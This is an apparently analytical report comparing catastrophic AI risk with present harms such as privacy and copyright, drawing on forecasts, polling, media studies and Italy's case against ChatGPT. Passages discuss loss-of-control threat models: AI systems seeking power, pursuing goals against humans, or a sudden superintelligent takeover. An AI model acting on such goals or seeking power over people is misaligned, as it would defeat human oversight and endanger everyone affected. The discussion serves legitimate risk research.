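In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks under two scenarios, one in which governments and organisations carry on as they are and one in which they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers. On average, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5 per cent in the first scenario and 12 per cent in the second. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average probability fell from 21 to 12 per cent.

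Taken literally, these are cuts of more than 40 per cent, hundreds of times what the illustrative safety law needs, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them that way. The figures summarise beliefs, and different experts may have imagined quite different policies, none of which was a single bill. "Catastrophic" could also mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. At $10 million a life, a million deaths comes to $10 trillion, so the threshold for an expert thinking of a plague was a hundred times higher than for one thinking of a financial crash.

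### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Forecasting tournaments using a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, produced probability estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, according to Saeri and colleagues. Spread over seven or eight years, that is between about 1 in 80,000 and 1 in 2,000 a year. Forecasters might therefore give a figure of 1 in 10,000, though this does not establish whether a government should take such estimates into account.

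Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that policy should not rest on such estimates. They accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential danger it may be too late to act, but they see no reliable way to estimate the probability beforehand. Insurers can predict car accidents from records of similar drivers, but there are no records of similar extinctions. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a deadly asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a 2022 tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3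 per cent, and the median specialist forecaster at 0.38 per cent. The estimates of an expert at the 75th percentile and a forecaster at the 25th differed by at least a factor of 100. In the table above, a factor of 100 is the difference between needing to cut the risk by 0.15 per cent and by 15 per cent.

Track records cannot settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. With a standard scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be confident which of them was better. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that an expert's hunch is a poor one. They want governments to adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

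A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because people can check who predicts AI progress accurately. That is true of AI progress but doesn't address the point about very rare events. A better reply is that the estimates needn't be precise. Shulman and Thornley note that a risk often needs only to exceed some low value. If a safety law would cut the illustrative risk by 1 per cent, it beats the copyright law whenever the yearly probability is above about 1 in 67,000. Someone can be confident that the probability is above that level without knowing whether it is 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000.

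Pandemic risk can be estimated partly from the historical record. Shulman and Thornley point out that the world has had about one pandemic as damaging as Covid-19 per century, and that Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would therefore justify spending up to $32 billion a year, and this calculation doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented. So Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism seems strong for loss of control and weaker for engineered disease, although the Covid figures don't measure how much AI adds to the danger. The misuse and security incidents of 2026 involved AI systems already in use, which also makes it harder to call the whole subject speculative. But they came nowhere near mass death, so they do little to narrow the estimates of catastrophic risk.

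A reader commenting on the essay raised a different problem. Policymakers need to estimate what a measure would change, but for AI it is unclear what would happen without one, since companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. This uncertainty undermines any claim about how much risk a safety law would remove, and also Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably make the risk worse.

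In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticises the reasoning behind the forecasts rather than the forecasts themselves. According to a standard argument for loss of control, advanced AI systems will seek power because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of it. Thorstad answers that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks because he also cares about other things. To conclude that AI systems will cause a catastrophe, proponents have to show that many systems would care so little about everything else that they would permanently disempower humanity. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor a leading mathematical one establishes this. He also concludes that governments' interest in existential risk needs a correspondingly strong case.

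He is probably right that the argument has a gap, but he has less evidence that the gap will remain. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it declined. That answer is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would act. His criticism also doesn't address misuse, where a person such as a terrorist supplies the motive.

### What an economist would spend

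Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much a society should pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he derives the answer as a product of three numbers:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 per person. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in spending lowers that risk by 0.01 per cent of its size, the best amount to spend is about 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent of GDP. Jones considers these figures cautious. His fuller model has a baseline risk of 1 per cent over ten years and assumes that spending could remove half of that risk. The best policy in that case is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. Across ten million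 simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026).

In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. If the risk in the baseline model is 0.1 per cent over the decade (about 1 in 10,000 a year) instead of 1 per cent, the best amount drops from 15.8 per cent of GDP to zero. So even when the expected loss is a trillion dollars, the best amount to spend can be zero if each dollar reduces the risk too little. The average of 8.1 per cent is also less informative than it looks. Jones drew the risk evenly from between 0 and 2 per cent, so most of his simulated worlds are fairly dangerous by assumption. And the average of the best amounts isn't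 the best amount for a government that doesn't know which world it is in.

Even so, Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, shows that a serious case for spending to reduce catastrophic risk doesn't depend on certainty or exotic assumptions. That case is for funding, though, and a legislature can fund safety research without giving up many days of hearings on copyright.

### Future people and present rights

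Longtermists, who regard improving the distant future as a key moral priority, would say that the illustration leaves out most of what is at stake, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might otherwise have been born. If those lives count in full, hardly any present harm could take priority over preventing extinction. Many people reject the idea that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley also object that the argument would require governments to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes even a tiny chance that God exists a reason to believe.

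These doubts don't affect the trillion dollars. The illustration counts nobody unborn, and neither does Jones's baseline.

Pricing rights is a more serious problem for the calculation. The $1.5 billion covers lost income, but an author who would have refused to license her book at any price has lost control of it as well as a fee. Someone whose medical history a chatbot reveals may have lost no money. If having a right means other people may not override it just because they would gain more than the holder would lose, adding up gains and losses is the wrong procedure.

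Fair use in copyright law and legitimate interest in data protection law both let a company go ahead without permission if the balance of considerations favours it. The objection doesn't give present harms automatic priority, because a government that must protect people's data presumably must protect their lives too. It does count against a government overlooking unlawful copying in exchange for a company's promise to be careful about bioweapons, because the authors whose work was copied never agreed to give up their rights for everyone else's safety.

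### Whether present harms could add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions the assumption behind this comparison that present harms and catastrophic risk are separate concerns. People usually picture what she calls decisive risk, a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. She contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

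She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices to steal identities, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens, the citizens resist, and the governments respond with more surveillance. Each problem makes the others worse, as when one power station fails and overloads the next. Past some threshold, a modest shock makes everything collapse.

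Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make the more limited claim that AI is already an existential risk factor, a term they borrow for something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might lead the combatants to develop more dangerous weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI qualifies because of how it changes information security and the balance of power between states, companies and citizens.

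Privacy fits both accounts well. Personal data feeds surveillance and manipulation, and a government that knows everything about its citizens is hard to remove. Copyright fits less well. The closest example in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper is a 2021 dispute over Australia's proposal to make platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Companies might put the same pressure on governments over safety rules, but that would still fall far short of the end of civilisation. In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, lost licence fees would matter much less than lost jobs.

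Neither paper estimates how likely its route is. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the thresholds lie and says that not every social risk is existential. The argument therefore can't show that every present harm deserves the priority of a catastrophe, but it does mean that a privacy law might be worth more than the value of preventing breaches. In the illustration, a privacy law that also cut the catastrophic risk by 0.01 per cent would be worth another $100 million a year. Someone would still have to justify the 0.01 per cent, which is no easier than justifying an estimate of a safety law's effect.

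### Measures that both sides could support

People can also support the same measure for different reasons. Stix and Maas borrow from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people set aside a disagreement they can't resolve soon because a practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was reached this way. Stix and Maas suggest that such agreements on AI could cover limits on military uses, measures against disinformation and support for technology that protects privacy. They warn that an agreement of this kind may break down as soon as circumstances change, cut short a debate that would have led to a better result, or be worded so vaguely that nobody has to do anything.

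Vagueness is the main danger with training-data transparency. An author needs to know whether her book is in the dataset, and a privacy regulator needs to know which websites a company scraped and what it filtered out. A biosecurity expert wants to know whether the model was trained on papers about making viruses more contagious, but would not want a list of those papers published. All three could support a "training-data transparency act". A general public summary would satisfy none of them, and full publication would alarm the biosecurity expert. A workable law would need detailed public disclosure of sources, with a confidential annex for the dangerous ones.

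Independent audits are more promising. Saeri and colleagues' experts held the developers of general-purpose models highly responsible for nearly all the risks in the study, so auditors would visit the same companies for both purposes. Both kinds of audit also share the same main difficulty, which is getting outsiders access to a company's models and records. But checking whether a model can help make a weapon is different work from checking where its training data came from. If a law pays for only one team and doesn't say what the team must examine, the two concerns will compete for the auditors' time instead of the legislature's.

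Liability works much better for present harms than for catastrophes. An author or a patient can sue, prove a loss and collect, but after a catastrophe there may be nobody able to pay. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, about 55 times the annual revenue that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen report for Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021. A company that can lose no more than it owns has too little reason to guard against a loss of that size. People worried about catastrophe can still support liability, since it may deter smaller accidents and make companies keep better records. But they will also want compulsory insurance or safety rules that apply before any harm occurs.

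The two concerns can conflict in research. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes harms that come from an AI system's competence from harms that come from its incompetence. Someone worried about incompetence may want researchers to stop models from making things up. That would help people whom chatbots falsely accuse of crimes, but it would also make a model's instructions more reliable for someone planning a poisoning. Privacy harms can also come from competence, as when a model recites someone's real address.

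### Keeping records of users

The conflict is sharpest over records of what people type. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon is unlikely to ask for it in one message. He might spread innocent-looking questions over several weeks, and a company can recognise the pattern only if it keeps his conversations and can link them. Longer storage and better identification therefore help detect misuse, but data protection requires nearly the opposite. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and almost none of them are planning an attack. A thief could steal any stored conversation, and a government could demand it. A large enough archive would also help build the surveillance that worries Kasirzadeh, so a measure against one kind of catastrophe could contribute to another.

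A company can reduce the conflict by storing only the conversations that an automatic filter flags, limiting which employees can read them, keeping them out of training data and quickly deleting the rest. It can't eliminate the conflict, because a patient attacker may write nothing that the filter would flag until the company has deleted his earlier questions. Someone still has to decide how many such attackers to miss to protect everyone else's privacy.

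The GDPR's legitimate-interest test gives European law a procedure for weighing the two. Preventing mass murder is a legitimate interest, but it doesn't justify keeping all records indefinitely if a less intrusive method would work. The company would have to explain what it could detect with a year of records that it couldn't with a month. The result of the illustrative calculation depends on the same question of marginal effect, and a company with its own logs is better placed to answer it than a legislature that has to guess about extinction.

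## What experiments and counts show about attention

Hearing that AI might kill everyone could make people care less about biased algorithms and lost jobs, or it could make them distrust AI altogether and care more. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested which happens. Their study is the most direct evidence so far on the distraction argument, but it covers only the general public. Researchers studying newspapers and governments have mostly counted how often each subject comes up.

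### The Zurich experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for research. The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results.

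In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across topics.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this "capability" question mixed up probability and severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third experiment.

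These were the effects of reading the catastrophe headlines:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
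| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, because testing dozens of them will produce a few impressive results by luck.

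The headlines about catastrophe made existential harm seem more plausible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are also positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. In the seventh, from the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less. The distraction argument predicts this effect, but it is not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

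The fall seen in May did not recur in the third experiment, in June. The published p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. It is unclear why the two results differ. Half the May participants were British, and everyone in May rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas the June participants rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right and is a little weaker than the claim in their title. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

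Hoes and Gilardi also report that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. In the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely and AI as more capable of causing them, but they rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact. These ratings don't establish people's priorities, because someone might prioritize a harm they consider less likely.

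The article names bias, misinformation and job losses among the immediate harms, but doesn't mention privacy or copyright. An illustrator's loss of commissions to an image generator might count as a job loss. But the finding would apply to a chatbot leaking someone's medical history only if people think about privacy much as they think about bias.

### What the experiments could not detect

Participants read the headlines and answered in the same session, so the experiments can't show whether any effect lasted a week or what years of such headlines do. By February 2024 everyone in the control group had lived through the extinction warnings of 2023. If those warnings had already changed people's priorities, five more headlines might have made little difference.

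A rating scale also lets people be worried about everything. A participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two experiments, and recorded whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI, which comes closer to political behaviour. However, the article's tests of distraction all use ratings, and they examine only whether catastrophic risk distracts people from present harms. Data from the group that read about immediate harms could help show whether the reverse also happens.

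### Whether the ranking still holds

The Zurich answers are more than two years old, and AI systems have changed a great deal since then. None of the 2026 polls repeats the Zurich questions, so any comparison is rough.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. This suggests that most of the public does not consider extinction too far-fetched to worry about. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said people were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. This only partly supports the Zurich ranking, because harm by other people includes present-day scams as well as a possible engineered pandemic.

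The share of people who see AI as a threat to humanity depends heavily on how the question is worded. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could do so. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, only 27 per cent said extinction from AI was *likely* (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

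Only 6 per cent of those voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25 per cent thought extinction likely without naming it. That leaves about 2 per cent who did both. Roughly 7 per cent of the people who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the difference may not be real. There is little sign that concern about extinction displaced other priorities, even among voters who thought it likely.

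According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about human extinction from AI rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. If the distraction argument is right, liberals should now worry less about bias or privacy, but the trend in answers to a single question about extinction can't test that.

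Jobs remain a prominent concern in polls about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March 2026 survey, which has the same title as its September one, 7 in 10 Americans said AI would cut jobs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, and that they fear for jobs. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an October AP-NORC poll that found similar worries about work in both parties. None of these headline findings is about copyright or personal data.

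Americans probably still consider present harms more likely than extinction, and the gap in concern has probably narrowed. Only a repeat of the Zurich questions could confirm either. AI researchers may see the risks differently from the public. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 per cent said existential risk worried them most. But no single worry dominated, and the most common answers, "malicious use" (11 per cent) and "misuse" (10 per cent), could include a biological weapon.

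### A test of campaign messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked what would get people to act. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public over AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

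The survey used maximum difference scaling, which, unlike the Zurich ratings, forces respondents to choose between messages. Each question showed four randomly selected messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent answered 15 questions and saw each message about three times on average. A theme scores above zero if respondents picked its messages as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

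Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and the three messages about children scored similarly. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall. Most demographic groups ranked it worst or second worst, and even 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it only fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues design campaigns, and the result supports the kind they recommend, which starts from jobs and children. On the other hand, they had no obvious wish to see existential risk fail. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they hope that public pressure over everyday harms will produce audits, testing and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. (They concede that it might instead produce only age limits on chatbots.)

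A more serious problem is that choosing a message in a survey is different from writing to a senator. The study's focus groups suggest that this difference matters most for jobs, the winning theme. People cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of the threat to them as political, and often felt that retraining was their own responsibility. The survey also used only three messages per theme, a small sample of what a campaigner could say, so one unpopular message about an AI therapist was enough to lower the average for mental health.

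The low score for existential risk still counts against one version of the distraction argument. If extinction is the least compelling of six themes, it is unlikely to draw much public attention away from present harms. Weapons of mass destruction scored higher, so this point applies more to runaway AI than to catastrophic risk as a whole.

The result isn't good news for authors or privacy campaigners either. The test had no theme on copyright or privacy, so nobody knows how either would have ranked. Other present harms may be their strongest competitors for public sympathy. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 with news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Search data are a crude measure, but a legislature that responds to such a case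 will probably start with children's safety, which could crowd out a bill on training data as easily as a bill on bioweapons could.

### What newspapers cover

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, counted the AI risks described in English-language news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. They collected 31,252 articles that mentioned AI and used GPT-4o, a language model, to pick out the 12,385 that described negative effects. Nearly two-thirds of those were American. GPT-4o then sorted the effects into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines dozens of earlier lists. Its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 300.

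Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, used the same catalogue to examine American state governments. They found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 had published reports. They recorded which risks each report mentioned, and compared this with how often the same risks appear in the 65 research documents behind the repository. Because both teams used the same seven domains, their counts fit in one table:

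| Domain | News articles | State reports | Research documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36% | 61% | 76% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33% | 61% | 71% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | 61% | 70% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19% | 61% | 75% |
| Misinformation | 19% | 44% | 46% |
| Privacy and security | 15% | 44% | 68% |
| Human-computer interaction, such as overreliance | 9% | 33% | 49% |

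The news column gives totals for the six countries. An article usually covers one or two risks and a report covers many, so it makes sense to compare the columns' rankings but not their percentages.

Privacy and security ranked sixth of the seven domains in news coverage. Its share ranged from 14.4 per cent of articles in the United States to 18.8 per cent in Israel, and it was the only domain without a statistically significant difference between countries. The domain includes attacks on AI systems as well as leaks of personal data, so privacy alone would have a smaller share.

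Neither copyright nor catastrophic risk has its own category. A story about a novelist suing an AI company might fall under socioeconomic harm, which includes the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, but so might a story about layoffs or the electricity that data centres use. Weapons are in the same domain as scams and disinformation. System safety covers AI systems that pursue their own goals, but also systems that don't work, so loss of control accounts for at most the 19 per cent of coverage in that domain, and probably much less.

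Outlets with different politics can report different dangers within the same category of AI harm, so two legislators could both call AI dangerous after reading quite different news about it. Allaham and colleagues compared American articles using ratings of each outlet's political bias. Stories about system safety tended to concern mass harm or extinction in right-wing outlets and unreliable chatbots in left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets were the most likely to cover misuse (43 per cent of articles, against 36 per cent on the left) and discrimination (36 against 25 per cent), though they often meant discrimination against conservatives. They were less likely than left-wing outlets to cover socioeconomic harm (26 against 37 per cent).

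These figures combine nearly three years of articles, so they can't show whether privacy stories became rarer when extinction stories became more common. Allaham and colleagues also had to leave out most of the articles they had identified, many of them behind paywalls.

### What state committees wrote down

The state reports, which are closer to lawmaking, hardly mention catastrophe. None of the 18 mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, a risk that appears in 48 per cent of the research documents. If each report had a 48 per cent chance of mentioning it, the probability that all 18 would omit it would be less than 1 in 100,000. Three reports, or about 16 per cent, mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57 per cent of the research documents. (The paper also gives 13 per cent, which is impossible with 18 reports.) Migineishvili and colleagues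 conclude that the committees significantly underemphasised unlikely but severe scenarios.

Privacy received more attention. Eight reports, or 44 per cent, mentioned AI systems obtaining, leaking or inferring sensitive information, compared with 59 per cent of the research. With so few reports, that gap could be due to chance. Intellectual property again has no figure of its own and appears only as an example of a risk to entertainment and marketing. The nearest category, the devaluation of human effort, came up in two reports, or 11 per cent, compared with 35 per cent of the research.

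Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The repository consists of documents chosen because they list risks, while the committees had wider tasks. Many committees wanted to attract business or improve public services, and overall the committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry.

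Even so, the reports count against the strong form of the distraction argument. Ten of the 18 didn't mention the privacy risk, and talk of runaway AI can't be the reason, because the reports contained none. Enthusiasm for economic growth is a more plausible explanation. But a committee report is only a rough guide to what a legislature will do. California's 2023 report was one of the 18, and two years later the state enacted SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk.

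### Legislators' time

None of these studies measures whether legislators who spend more time on catastrophe spend less on copyright or data protection. In September 2026, the research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still treated the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention as an open question. It discusses the Zurich result alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Both could be true, since a government may neglect a problem that its citizens still care about.

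Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who criticised estimates of existential risk with Sayash Kapoor, once made the distraction argument but now thinks it fails for policy too. When the Zurich paper appeared, he said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction's effect on individual opinion from its effect on the coalitions that lobby governments. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics groups had often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together. He follows the subject closely, but this is his impression and not a measurement.

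A direct study would need monthly counts of hearings, bills and staff time on each subject, and on some subjects unrelated to AI, before and after a sudden increase in attention to catastrophe such as the one in May 2023. Hearings would be hard to sort by subject, because senators can ask the same witness about both extinction and copyright. A fall in copyright hearings also wouldn't prove crowding out. A committee might drop the subject because its members were waiting for the courts to decide dozens of pending lawsuits.

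## Existing law at work: Italy's order against ChatGPT and the American copyright suits

The GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016, and the American Copyright Act of 1976 have been used against AI companies more than any other laws that predate ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority invoked the GDPR four months after ChatGPT's release. American authors and publishers began suing chatbot makers in 2023, and many of their cases are ongoing.

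### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' credit cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), read about the fault in the press and opened an investigation without waiting for a complaint. The leak was small. The decision that ended the investigation, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), put the number of Italians potentially affected at 440.

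On 30 March, while people were still signing the pause letter, the Garante ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked its Italian users. The Garante had looked well beyond the leak. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four grounds for the order. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data. It had no proper legal basis for using that data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. And OpenAI did nothing to check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13.

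The second ground could have led the Garante to order the models withdrawn, if OpenAI had no right to the data. Instead, on 11 April, it set nine conditions for ChatGPT's return, none of which required OpenAI to retrain or delete a model. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training and let people object to that use, even if they had never used ChatGPT. It also had to correct false statements about people or, if that was technically impossible, erase the data. To train on users' data, it had to rely on consent or legitimate interest instead of its contract with them. The other conditions covered a publicity campaign about these measures in the Italian media, and age checks.

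ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that OpenAI had met enough of the conditions for the Garante to lift the ban on 28 April. OpenAI had published the notice and an online form through which Europeans could object or ask for deletion, and it had chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis. It required new users to give a date of birth, blocked those under 13 and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed. OpenAI said only that it was still looking into how to correct false statements.

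The episode took 29 days and required no parliamentary time. Italians got limited benefits, because a form helps only people who know about it and does not change what a model has already learned. But few legislatures could have obtained even that much in a month, and OpenAI also offered some of the changes to people outside Italy.

### What happened to the fine

The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 announced a fine of €15 million, about 1.6 per cent of OpenAI's 2023 turnover. The legal maximum was 4 per cent, or roughly €38 million. OpenAI was fined €9 million for its failings over legal basis, notices and age checks, €320,000 for not reporting the leak to the Italian authority, and the remaining €5.68 million over the publicity campaign. It had arranged a newspaper interview and some advertisements without agreeing their content with the Garante, which doubted that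 they would reach enough people.

The Garante faulted OpenAI for being unable to show that it had chosen any legal basis before it started training. It did not decide whether legitimate interest, the basis OpenAI later chose, can justify training a model on the personal data of a whole population. It referred the question of false statements to the Irish authority, along with other breaches that it regarded as continuing.

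OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. The Rome court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, and annulled it on 18 March 2026. It ruled only on the first ground, which concerned the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. Under that rule, a company that handles data across the EU answers mainly to the lead authority in the country of its main establishment. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment. The Garante had already begun formal proceedings by then but didn't reach a decision until November.

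The Garante had anticipated this problem, so it referred the continuing breaches to Ireland and kept only those it considered finished. The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless an authority has already made a final decision. It added that judges would otherwise have to examine the merits of a case to determine which authority could bring it. The court therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) describes the result as a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits.

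The ruling may have left nobody able to punish OpenAI's breaches, which would be even worse for privacy campaigners. In *Establish, Then Escape?*, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's establishment there, and the breaches were over before that establishment existed. Christakis and Monga point to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no establishment in the EU, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end every pending case about its past conduct by opening an office in one EU country a month before a fine was due. They think the question should go to the EU's Court of Justice, which might see it differently.

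*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) counts the Italian fine as the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the period when companies launched generative AI. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations of ChatGPT in 2023, but none had published a decision. The paper still credits regulators with several successes that involved no fine. In June 2024, under pressure from the Irish authority, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and measures to remove identifying details. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to the High Court to stop X, formerly Twitter, from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and within weeks X agreed to stop permanently.

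European regulators have therefore had more success halting companies' plans than punishing past conduct. People whose data is at stake might well prefer this. But a settlement with one company doesn't clarify the law for others, and the European Commission has since proposed changing that law.

### Why Anthropic's pirated books were a separate matter

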